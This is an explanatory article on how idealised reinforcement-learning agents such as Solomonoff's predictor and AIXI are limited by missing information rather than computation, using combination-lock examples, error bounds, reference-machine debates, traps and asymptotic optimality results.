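# Limits of information and limits of computation in ideal reinforcement-learning agents

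## What is the difference between lacking information and lacking computation?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. It takes actions, receives observations and a numerical reward in return, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It may fail to find the right action because its observations don't determine what that action is, or because it lacks the time or memory to work out what they imply. An information-theoretic limit is a bound on what an agent can learn from a given history of observations, however much it computes. A computational limit is a bound on what it can work out with a given amount of time and memory, even when its observations determine the answer.

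Theorists separate a lack of information from a lack of computation by studying idealised agents with unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, considers every computable hypothesis about its data and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, uses the same kind of weighting to choose actions. Both still have firm limits, which cannot be due to a shortage of computation.

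### Agents, environments and histories

In the most general version of the problem, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment (whatever receives the agent's actions) returns an observation and a reward. The history is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

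A policy gives the probability of each next action for every possible history. Similarly, an environment gives the probability of each next observation and reward for every history and action. The value of a policy in an environment is the average total reward it earns there, usually with later rewards discounted. Most commonly, a reward *k* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, which keeps an endless sum of rewards finite.

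If the agent knew its environment, the best policy would be the one with the highest value there. Because it doesn't, a Bayesian agent starts from a prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses about the environment before seeing any data. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It then plans for the highest average reward across the hypotheses, using their current weights. The resulting policy is the best one given the agent's beliefs, but it may be far from the best policy in its actual environment.

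Most work in the field assumes a simpler environment, a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Observations in an MDP are called states, and an agent that knows the process can act well without any memory. Leike drops the MDP assumption, along with the common assumption that an agent can recover from any mistake.

### Counting observations and counting steps

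According to Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), perhaps the two most important questions about efficient reinforcement learning are how much data an agent must collect to learn and how much computation it needs to use that data. The amount of data is called the sample complexity, which is the number of observations or interactions the agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. The amount of computation, counted in elementary steps of calculation, is called the computational complexity.

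"A stated level of performance" usually has a precise form. An algorithm is probably approximately correct, or PAC, if with probability at least 1 − δ it produces a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. For an MDP with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the number of episodes needed as *SAH*³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 40 million episodes. This is the worst case among MDPs of that size, and many need fewer. But in the worst case no algorithm does substantially better, however much computing power it has.

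Now suppose that the agent already has the full table of transition probabilities and rewards. It needs no samples, but it still has to plan. One standard method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of each action in each state and repeatedly corrects it using the guesses for the states that follow. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) explains that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 700 sweeps cut the error a thousandfold. But each sweep visits every entry in the table, so a sweep takes longer as the table grows. The Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, has 128 bytes of memory and so, by Leike's count, up to 256^128 states, a number with 309 digits. Its games never reach most of these states, but no computer could store a table that covered them all.

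Kakade calls a lack of information "real ignorance" and a lack of computation "computational ignorance". A chess or backgammon program can improve by playing millions of games against itself, computing each one from rules it had from the start. Kakade therefore treats the number of simulated games as a measure of computation, although such a program is usually said to learn from samples. A helicopter pilot's flight data, by contrast, provide new information, because nobody could have derived them from what the autopilot's designers already knew.

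Data and computation can substitute for each other to some extent. Leike notes that methods that build a model of the environment and plan inside it tend to need less data, but more computation, than methods that learn a policy directly. However, *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, 2022) describes a class of tasks that can be solved with a modest number of queries but have no efficient algorithm unless the problem classes NP and RP are equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

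### The unlimited-computation test

We can tell which limit is responsible for an error by supposing that the agent had unlimited computation but the same history, prior and goal. The error is computational if it would then disappear, and not if it would remain.

The distinction is older than reinforcement learning. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon separated "theoretical secrecy", a cipher's security against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, from "practical secrecy", the work needed to break a cipher whose solution is unique. His main example is simple substitution, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another, giving 26! (about 4 × 10^26) possible keys. With 15 letters of intercepted text, many English messages fit about equally well, so even an enemy with unlimited computation would have to guess. With 50 letters, there is essentially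 one solution. Shannon put the threshold at about 30 letters. If the same codebreaker fails to break the same cipher, the cause is too little information below that length and too little computation above it. So it makes little sense to call a problem "informational" or "computational" without saying how much the agent has observed.

Chess players lack only computation, since they know the rules and can see the board. *unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, recounts how Shannon in 1950 described a program that would play perfectly by searching the entire tree of legal moves. No one could run it. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, and its builders needed several new ideas as well as faster machines. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows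 from the one before. This branching is why searching the game takes so much computation, but Poe wrongly concluded that it made machine play impossible.

Leike points out that unlimited computation would make chess, Go and backgammon trivial but would not solve the general reinforcement-learning problem, because the agent would still have to find out what its environment is.

### Three locks

Suppose a door has 40 switches, each of which can be up or down. Only one of the 2^40 possible settings (about 1.1 trillion) opens it.

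Lock A gives no clue to the right setting. The agent sets the switches and pulls the handle, and the door opens or it doesn't. If every setting is equally likely at the start, an agent that never repeats a setting needs about 5.5 × 10^11 tries on average, which takes some 17,000 years at one try a second. A year of tries at that rate rules out about 0.003% of the settings. A better computer doesn't help, because each failure eliminates exactly one setting and leaves the others equally likely, with nothing further to calculate. An agent might get lucky early, so the comparison has to be between averages.

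Lock A is hard because it has many settings and gives no feedback on individual switches. If the panel clicked whenever a switch was in the right position, about 40 tries would be enough. Theorists use both versions as standard test cases. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in the classic combination lock, where the learner can see its progress, the number of samples needed grows only as a power of the lock's length. For the silent version, *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) proves that an agent with *A* actions that sees nothing informative until step *m* needs on the order of *A*^(*m*−1) samples. With two actions and 40 uninformative steps, this is again 2^40.

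Even the helpful lock can appear to give no information if the agent explores poorly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that when an agent usually repeats the action it currently rates best and occasionally picks one at random, its losses grow exponentially with the length of the combination lock. The sample complexity of a task therefore refers to the best possible strategy, and many failed attempts by one agent are weak evidence that the task itself requires that many. The unlimited-computation test holds the history fixed for the same reason, since an agent with more computation would have explored better from the start and would by now have seen different things. Whether it could have gathered better evidence is a separate question.

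Lock B has the same 40 switches and a small display, which shows the code scrambled by a function that everyone knows. The function is one-to-one, so only one setting could have produced the displayed output. It is easy to compute, but there is no known shortcut for working back from the output to the input. An agent with unlimited computation runs the function on every setting, finds the one that matches, and opens the door on the first try. A limited agent can do the same more slowly, needing up to 2^40 evaluations, or about 18 minutes at a billion per second. With 128 switches, the limited agent's search could take about 10^22 years, while the unlimited agent would still open the door on the first try.

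An observer couldn't tell a limited agent at a 128-switch Lock B from an agent at a 128-switch Lock A, because both flip switches and fail. But a discovery about algorithms could help only the agent at Lock B. The claim that Lock B's scrambling function is hard to invert is a hardness assumption, an unproved statement that some problem has no fast algorithm. Cryptographers have many candidates for functions that are hard to invert, but no proof that any exist. If somebody found a fast way to invert the one behind the display, anyone with an ordinary computer could open Lock B at once.

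Lock C draws a new random code before every try, so the agent cannot eliminate settings. A setting that just failed is as likely as any other to work next. The average wait is 2^40 tries, twice that of Lock A, or about 35,000 years at one try a second. The larger difference is that an agent that opens Lock A then has the code for good, while an agent that opens Lock C has learned nothing about the next code. A cipher has the corresponding property, which Shannon called perfect secrecy, when seeing the intercepted text does not change the probability of any message. Both locks count as informational limits under the test, but more experience can remove only the limit at Lock A.

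Real failures often come from lacking both information and computation, and the test can separate the two. Suppose a lock has 148 switches, and its display shows a scrambled form of the correct settings for the first 128 but nothing about the other 20. An agent with limited computation never opens it. An agent with unlimited computation unscrambles the 128 settings at once, but the other 20 switches still have about a million possible settings, and finding the right one takes six days on average at one try per second. Those six days are due to missing information, and any further delay is due to limited computation.

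### Why two categories are not enough

An error that survives the test can come from a bad prior rather than missing information. Suppose an agent at Lock B starts out almost certain that touching the panel will bring it only misery. The display determines the code and the agent has all the computation it could use, but it doesn't touch the panel, so the door stays shut. More computation only lets the agent follow its bad prior more faithfully.

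An agent at Lock C might instead assume, as it would at Lock A, that the code is fixed. It tries the 2^40 settings one by one, ruling out each that fails. There is about a 37% chance that none of them opens the door, in which case the agent has refuted every hypothesis it had, and Bayes' rule gives it no next step. It lacks the hypothesis that the code changes, and neither a longer history nor a faster processor can supply a hypothesis that its prior left out.

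Besides missing information and missing computation, then, an agent can fail because of:

- a bad prior, such as the "dogmatic prior" that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes, a strong belief that any departure from one arbitrary policy will mean zero reward for ever after;
- a trap, a situation, entered by an action, from which high reward can never be regained, as when one wrong setting welds the bolt shut;
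- an environment outside the agent's hypotheses, like the changing code for an agent that considers only fixed ones;
- an ideal that no program computes, so that every real agent falls short of it by some margin.

That last entry complicates the test because "unlimited computation" only has to mean a very large finite amount for the locks, enough to run a function 2^128 times, but no finite amount is enough for AIXI. Leike proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on what AIXI would do. Such programs do exist for policies that come within any chosen margin of AIXI's expected reward. When AIXI serves as the unlimited agent in the comparison, theorists have to prove what it would do from its mathematical definition, because nobody can run it.

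## How much data does a predictor with unlimited computation need?

A predictor with unlimited computation can consider every hypothesis that a program can express. It still needs a prior, because many of those hypotheses fit any finite data but disagree about what comes next. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in 1964, and in 1978 he proved a limit on the total error of predictions based on it. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the source of the data.

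### Solomonoff's prior

Write the observations as a string of bits, x. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feed it coin flips instead of a program, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Most random input produces nothing of interest, but some of it will happen to be a working program. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. A program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

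M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts each program only up to the last bit it needs to print x. Otherwise, it would count the same program again for every possible string of unused bits after it.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that this preference for short programs follows from treating all programs alike. If every program of some large length ℓ is equally likely, a 10-bit program begins 2^(ℓ−10) of them and a 20-bit program begins only 2^(ℓ−20), so the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

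To predict, one conditions on the data. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Programs whose output contradicts x drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. If only two programs were left, a 50-bit one that continues with 1 and a 60-bit one that continues with 0, the next bit would be 1 with probability 1,024/1,025. (M(x0) and M(x1) add up to slightly less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing more. Dividing by M(x0) + M(x1) instead corrects this.)

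The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of one thousand 9s has a low K because a short loop can print it. A typical random thousand-digit number has a K of about 3,300 bits because no program that prints it is much shorter than the number itself. For a random source μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities. A fair coin therefore has a very small K, even though almost every long record of its flips has a large K.

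### The bound

Suppose that some computable source μ generates the data, where μ(x) is the probability that the data begin with x. The random input to the universal computer might happen to begin with the shortest program for μ, which has probability 2^(−K(μ)). The computer can then use the rest of the coin flips to draw a sequence with μ's probabilities, and that sequence begins with x with probability μ(x). So

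M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x),

up to a constant factor for the code that does the drawing. Everything else follows from this inequality.

Log loss is the standard score for predictions. A predictor that gave probability *q* to the bit that occurred loses log₂(1/*q*) bits. This is 0 bits if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave even odds, and 10 bits if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/1,024. Probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add, and M's total loss on x is log₂(1/M(x)). A predictor that knows μ has a total loss of log₂(1/μ(x)). By the inequality above, M's total loss exceeds this by at most K(μ) bits, however long the sequence runs.

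A bound on log loss also limits how far M's probabilities can be from the true ones. Suppose the true probability of a 1 at some step is *y* and M gives it *z*. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* uses the standard fact that the expected excess log loss at that step is at least 2(*y* − *z*)² nats, where one bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. The expected total squared error over all steps, with sequences drawn from μ, is therefore at most (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ).

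If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, about the information in 125 characters of plain text, then over all time the excess log loss is at most 1,000 bits and the total squared error is at most about 347. A step at which M's probability is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared error, so on average there can be at most about 34,700 steps with an error that large. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) give a limit of K(μ) ln 2 on the total squared error, which is twice as high only because they add the squared error in the probability of a 0 to the equal squared error in the probability of a 1.

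If the source is deterministic, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. A predictor that gives every actual bit probability 1 has zero loss, so M's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. Suppose a predictor always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability. It can be wrong only when M gave the actual bit a probability of one half or less, which adds at least 1 bit to M's loss. So it makes at most about 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

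No predictor could do much better on all such sequences because, as Chernov and colleagues note, one binary observation reveals at most one bit about the source. For example, a sequence of 1,000 coin flips followed by endless 0s has a K of little more than 1,000, and any predictor without advance access to the results will get about 500 of the flips wrong on average.

A predictor is like an agent facing the version of Lock A that clicks for each correct switch. It sees the right bit after every guess, so with 40 unknown bits it makes at most about 40 mistakes.

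### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. When observations are independent draws from one distribution, the error after *n* of them is typically of order 1/√*n*. Chernov and colleagues explain that M is too general to allow a useful statement of this kind about a particular step.

A sequence can have a short description and still change very late. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) mentions a Turing machine with six internal states that runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps before it halts. That number is a tower of exponents, 2^2^2^…, whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. The machine's rules fit in about 60 bits, so a sequence that is 0 until the machine would have halted and 1 from then on is simple. M will predict this sequence well for longer than any physical process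 could last, then get the switch wrong. No computable function of K bounds the time of the last mistake.

M allows for late surprises to some extent. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, after *n* ones in a row it gives a 0 a probability of 2^(−K(*n*)), up to a constant factor. This is higher when *n* is a simple number, so M gives a 0 a higher probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Both probabilities are very small, and they think the difference makes some sense because simple numbers are more often significant in the world.

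Data already seen can tighten the bound on future errors. Chernov and colleagues prove that after *n* observations x, the expected excess loss from then on is at most about K(μ|x) + K(*n*) bits, where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when given x. Their example is a source that repeatedly shows the same random picture, 512 by 512 pixels in 24-bit colour. K(μ) is about 6.3 million bits, so the original bound would allow millions of errors. After the picture has appeared once, a short program can copy it from the data, and the limit on future errors falls to a small constant. Past data lower the bound only as far as they shorten the description of what is still to come. If the future has little to do with the past, K(μ|x) stays near K(μ), and even a long history barely lowers the bound.

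Errors caused by real randomness never go away either. The bound limits only the excess error over an informed predictor, one that knows μ, and even that predictor is wrong half the time on a fair coin. Hutter also bounds the number of extra errors when both predictors guess each bit at random according to their own probabilities. If a source has K = 1,000 and the informed predictor makes a million errors on it, M makes at most about 38,000 more, or 4%. By the time the informed predictor has made 100 million errors, the excess is at most 0.4%.

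A predictor can also predict well without finding the true hypothesis. If two programs print the same sequence for ever, the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value whatever the predictor observes. This doesn't make its predictions worse, but it means the predictor can't learn from the sequence which of the two programs produced it.

When hypotheses agree on the data so far but differ later, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to another number in the same range. Suppose it is known to take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 goes to 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders after division by 19, fits equally well and sends 0 to 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit, and exactly one nineteenth of them give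 each possible answer for 0. A predictor that gave every function equal weight therefore could not generalise to unseen inputs, even with unlimited computation.

They apply this to image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the background. If the training pictures nearly always show water birds over water, the labels fit "has water behind it" almost as well as "is a water bird". They suggest that whether the algorithm or the data is at fault depends on what a Solomonoff predictor with the same prior knowledge would predict. If it would make the same mistake, a better general-purpose algorithm would not fix the problem, and somebody has to supply the missing data or assumptions.

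### The choice of reference machine

All these program lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal computer or programming language that runs the programs. The usual defence is that the choice matters only up to a constant, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Switching machines therefore increases the K of any object by at most the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), a source with K = 1,000 on one machine has a K of at most 9,000 on the other, and the limit on mistakes could rise from about 1,000 to about 9,000.

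But the interpreter may have to be arbitrarily long. For any sequence s, however irregular, there is a universal machine that prints s if its input begins with 1 and runs the rest of the input as an ordinary program if it begins with 0. On this machine, s has a K of 1, and the machine's version of M predicts s almost without error from the first bit. Another universal machine runs ordinary programs only after a password of a million 0s, and otherwise prints whatever its designer chose. Every ordinary source then needs an extra million bits, so the bound allows an extra million mistakes.

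Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for a short sequence x and any finite continuation, some machine makes M predict that continuation. They regard such machines as pathological and propose using only "natural" ones, those with a short interpreter on some agreed machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on that machine, and that picking the most natural one for the purpose would be circular. As a practical remedy, they suggest giving the predictor extensive background knowledge as earlier data, so that the sequence is no longer short.

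Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that "up to a constant" conceals how much depends on the order of the choices. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed before the machines are chosen, the difference can be "literally anything". For anyone with an actual dataset, the sequence is already fixed. If a computable source generates the data, the predictions on both machines converge to the source's probabilities, since each has a finite total error. However, Sterkenburg points out that for any two such predictors there are sequences on which they never come to agree.

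This is a serious objection to calling Solomonoff induction "the most data-efficient learner". There are infinitely many Solomonoff predictors, one for each universal machine, and for any finite dataset some are nearly perfect and others are terrible. Saying that real learning methods should come as close to the ideal as they can doesn't help, because Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method approximates some Solomonoff predictor, given a suitable machine. In his view, arguing for one machine over another is then hard to distinguish from arguing for particular assumptions about the world, which every learner needs anyway. A bad machine can do lasting damage to an agent that also acts, because the agent may never collect the data that would correct it.

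### Measuring a rival by what it already knew

Ebtekar and colleagues reply by changing the claim. They ask how much better any other predictor could do if its designers started from the same information, rather than looking for a language in which the world is simple.

The inequality behind the bound holds even if μ is not the true source. If μ is a rival predictor, M's total log loss on any sequence exceeds the rival's by at most K(μ) bits. This is true even if no program could have generated the sequence, so the guarantee does not depend on the assumption that the world is computable, which Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. But K(μ) can be enormous for a rival with a lot of specialised knowledge built in, and the guarantee is then weak.

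To fix this, Ebtekar and colleagues give the universal computer a second input, q, which programs can consult. It holds everything already available to the predictor, and they suggest imagining it as a snapshot of local storage and the World Wide Web. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program prints something beginning with x when it can read q. Using information in q adds little to a program's length if a short instruction can locate it. For example, a short command can download the full text of *Hamlet*. But no short command can fetch next year's sporting results, which a rival's code might contain.

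Let p be the complete code of a rival predictor, including any data stored in it. The information that p shares with x, given q, is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's log loss on x would fall if it were given p as well as q. By the theorem, the rival's log loss on x can be lower than that of M^q by at most that many bits, plus a constant that depends only on the machine.

This holds because a universal predictor that can read p can run p, so it does at most a constant worse than the rival. Letting it read q as well makes it worse by at most another constant. The rival's advantage over M^q is therefore, up to a constant, at most what M^q would gain from reading p.

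A predictor with no information about Lock A's code loses 40 bits on it, so a rival that predicts all 40 bits without error must have a program that shares about 40 bits of information with the code. If a rival's program contains a gigabyte of random numbers unrelated to the data, those numbers don't increase the advantage that the newer bound allows. The older bound counts the rival's whole program, so it would have allowed an advantage of eight billion bits.

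A second theorem in the paper limits a program's ability to write a better rival. If the program is *r* bits long and has access to q and unlimited random bits, the rival's code shares on average at most *r* bits of information with the data, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits is less than one in a million. The theorem holds however long the program runs.

A predictor with unlimited computation and only the data available in 1960 could have derived much of what engineers have worked out since, so knowing those results would not be an advantage over it. Knowing the readings of newer telescopes would be an advantage, as would knowing about unpredictable turns in politics and the arts. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of the design of modern language models the predictor could have derived.

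### Does the reply meet the objection?

This answers much of the objection. If the designers have access to a better programming language, q contains an interpreter for it, so a program needs only the interpreter's address. Starting with the wrong language therefore lengthens a program by only the length of that address, rather than the length of an interpreter. The theorem also accounts for the problematic machines that have the answer built in, because it counts the information about s needed to build a machine that favours s.

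The constants in both theorems, and the measure of shared information, still depend on the underlying computer. For the machine with the million-bit password, the constants are about a million bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out a rival with no relevant information winning by that much. Putting the whole Web into q doesn't help, since a program must get past the password before it can read q in any ordinary way. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on a small common machine, accessible from physics and chosen to keep the constants low. This is the "natural machine" assumption again, but it is easier to accept here because it covers only a minimal computer, and everything else that people know goes into q.

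Even with the same information and the same machine, a predictor's output depends on whether its past observations are given as history or as part of q. With *n* zeros as history, the probability it gives to a 1 tends to zero as *n* grows. If those zeros are in q and prediction starts afresh, that probability never falls below some fixed positive number. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that using history gives the lower total loss over a lifetime, while starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new episode.

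The theorems alone also don't establish that nobody could build a much better predictor. To reach that conclusion, the authors assume that every physical process is computable, so that an engineer's own thinking is a program working from information in q. If the engineer has seen something that q omits, the comparison is no longer between predictors with the same information. So the reply supports a relative claim, that no realistic method will do much better than M^q on log loss when given the same information. It doesn't show that M^q will predict well, and two people with different information can have different best predictors.

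The theorem holds for log loss, which rewards a predictor for hedging, but many tasks require a definite answer. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem fails if one counts mistakes instead. Adapting an argument of Hilary Putnam's, they construct a sequence by always choosing the bit to which M^q assigns the lower probability, so M^q gets every bit wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" gets at least half of the bits right, though neither predictor contains any information about the sequence. The limit of about 1,000 mistakes for a deterministic source with K = 1,000 still holds, because no program can generate this sequence. Generating it would require computing M^q, which no program can do.

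## What can an agent with unlimited computation still fail to learn by acting?

AIXI considers every computable environment and has unlimited computation, but it can still repeat a poor action forever because the observations that would correct it come only from actions it never takes. It can also face searches that take too long, mistakes it cannot undo, and environments outside its hypotheses.

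### AIXI's decision rule

A percept is an observation together with its reward. Solomonoff's predictor weighs programs that print a string of bits, while AIXI weighs programs that read the agent's actions one at a time and print a percept after each. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the probability of a series of percepts, given a series of actions, as

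ξ(percepts | actions) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print those percepts when given those actions.

Conditioning on the history h, as with Solomonoff's M, gives ξ(e | h, a), the probability that the next percept is e if the agent takes action a. AIXI then scores each action:

The expected value of taking action a after history h is Q(h, a) = the sum over percepts e of ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ × the highest Q(hae, b) over next actions b], where ξ(e | h, a) is the probability the agent assigns to percept e, r is the reward in that percept, γ is the discount factor, and hae is the history extended by a and e.

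Here r is the reward in e, γ is the discount factor, and hae is the history extended by the action and the percept. AIXI takes the action with the highest score.

The sum averages over everything that might happen next. The "highest Q" term assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action at the following step, using whatever it has learned from e. Each later score contains its own sum and maximum, so the rule compares all possible plans, including plans to try something once and continue only if it works.

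The rule therefore gives information a value. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) illustrate this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* with an agent that has only two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action always giving 0 and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later starting steps. With γ = 0.9, and on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, always playing safe is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once, then returning to the safe one if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent explores.

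*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting "automatically, or rather, implicitly". AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough. No agent gets more reward on average across all computable environments, if they are weighted by AIXI's own prior. But an agent acts in only one environment, and a policy with the best average can do very badly there.

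### Only the chosen path produces data

The inequality behind Solomonoff's bound carries over to AIXI. If μ is the true environment, then ξ assigns the percepts that follow any sequence of actions at least 2^(−K(μ)) times their true probability. AIXI's total excess log loss on the percepts it receives is therefore at most about K(μ) bits. Leike and Hutter add that as AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value.

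But this bound doesn't cover percepts the agent would have received after other actions. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it always finds out whether the other guess would have been right. An agent that always turns left at a junction learns to predict the left-hand corridor very accurately, but its beliefs about the right-hand corridor may stay the same as in its prior. Two environments that differ only on the right give this agent the same history, so it can't tell them apart, however much it computes.

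### The cost of search

An agent can take a very long time to learn even an environment with no dangers. Suppose one sequence of H actions earns a reward and every other sequence produces the same blank result. If the agent can choose from A actions at each step, it has A^H sequences to try.

A preference for short programs helps if the hidden sequence is simple. An agent that tries sequences with shorter descriptions first reaches one with a *k*-bit description within about 2^(*k*+1) tries, so it would find "every switch up" almost at once. But without feedback, the agent may still need about 2^*k* tries, whereas a predictor makes only about *k* mistakes on a deterministic source that takes *k* bits to describe.

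Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for agents that receive partial and noisy feedback. Their agent starts with a list of N arbitrary environments, one of which is the true one. At each stage it looks for the policy for which two remaining environments' predictions of future reward differ most. If the difference is large enough, the agent follows that policy for a fixed period and compares the reward it receives with both predictions. It removes an environment from the list once the total error in that environment's predictions is too large. When the remaining environments' predictions differ little under every policy, the agent follows the best policy for the first environment on the list, which must then be close to the best for the true one.

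With high probability, the number of steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε below the best is at most of order

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues also construct N environments in which no algorithm can do substantially better. Each has N actions, of which one is slightly better than the rest, and it is a different one in each environment. Testing one action therefore gives almost no information about the others.

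For 1,000 environments, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 on a scale that runs to 100, the formula gives a billion steps. Doubling the number of environments doubles the number of steps. A predictor that starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses has an excess log loss of at most ten bits, and doubling the number of hypotheses raises that limit by only one bit.

The formula overstates the difficulty of learning when one test gives information about many environments at once. A list covering all Markov decision processes with a given number of states grows exponentially with that number, but the steps needed to learn such a process grow at most with the square of the number of states. Lattimore and colleagues report that no finite bound holds for all computable environments, the class that AIXI considers.

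### Traps

Suppose a room has two identical doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a reward of 0 forever. The left door gives 0 in environment L, and the right door gives 0 in environment R. If an agent opens the left door with probability *q*, its expected reward per step is 1 − *q* in L and *q* in R, so in at least one of them it can expect no more than half of the available reward.

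The agent learns which environment it is in as soon as it opens a door, but by then the information is useless. A predictor in the same position would make one wrong guess and be right from then on. The agent's loss is usually measured as regret, the expected reward it gives up by not following the best policy from the start. In the worse environment, its regret grows in proportion to time and is at least about 500,000 after a million steps.

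No agent can avoid every trap, so *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares an agent only with the best policy from its current position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best value from the same history shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its life so far shrinks to zero. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

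Both definitions ignore the damage a trap has already done. Once the agent has gone through the wrong door, every policy earns zero, so the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and colleagues point out that counting the steps on which an agent falls below the best value has the same defect. In some environments, the algorithm with the lowest count would head straight for a trap, because once inside it could never again do worse than the best policy available there.

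Even if an agent isn't penalised for falling into traps, no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, given a computable discount function. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", because each run pushes its value well below 0.5. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" makes "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never makes such a run, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first environment and never receives more than 0.5 per step, although a policy worth at least 0.75 is always available.

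An agent can achieve the weak version with the usual discounting if the environment is deterministic. Lattimore and Hutter's agent mostly acts on the first hypothesis consistent with its history, but at step *t* it begins, with probability 1/*t*, a burst of random actions lasting about log *t* steps. The bursts have to get longer over time because reaching the reward may require a sequence of actions of any length.

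How an agent discounts the future affects whether it can learn to act optimally. Suppose an agent looks further ahead as it ages, so that half of the weight it gives to the future always lies beyond twice its current age. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such an agent can't be even weakly asymptotically optimal. To rule out a better option, the agent may have to search for as long as it has already lived, and repeated searches of that length would take up a fixed share of its time.

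No deterministic program is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Given the program, one can write an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one the program would choose. This resembles the sequence on which the predictor M^q fails, where each bit is the one to which M^q assigns lower probability.

Random exploration makes strong asymptotic optimality possible. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* does so infinitely often, even though the probability shrinks to zero, so there is no last exploration after which the environment could change unnoticed. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) use this principle to build an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about its environment. They prove that Inq is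 strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it doesn't look further and further ahead over time.

### Exploration that stops

AIXI has no such extra exploration. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. Lattimore and Hutter report that his result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and that the main step is to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

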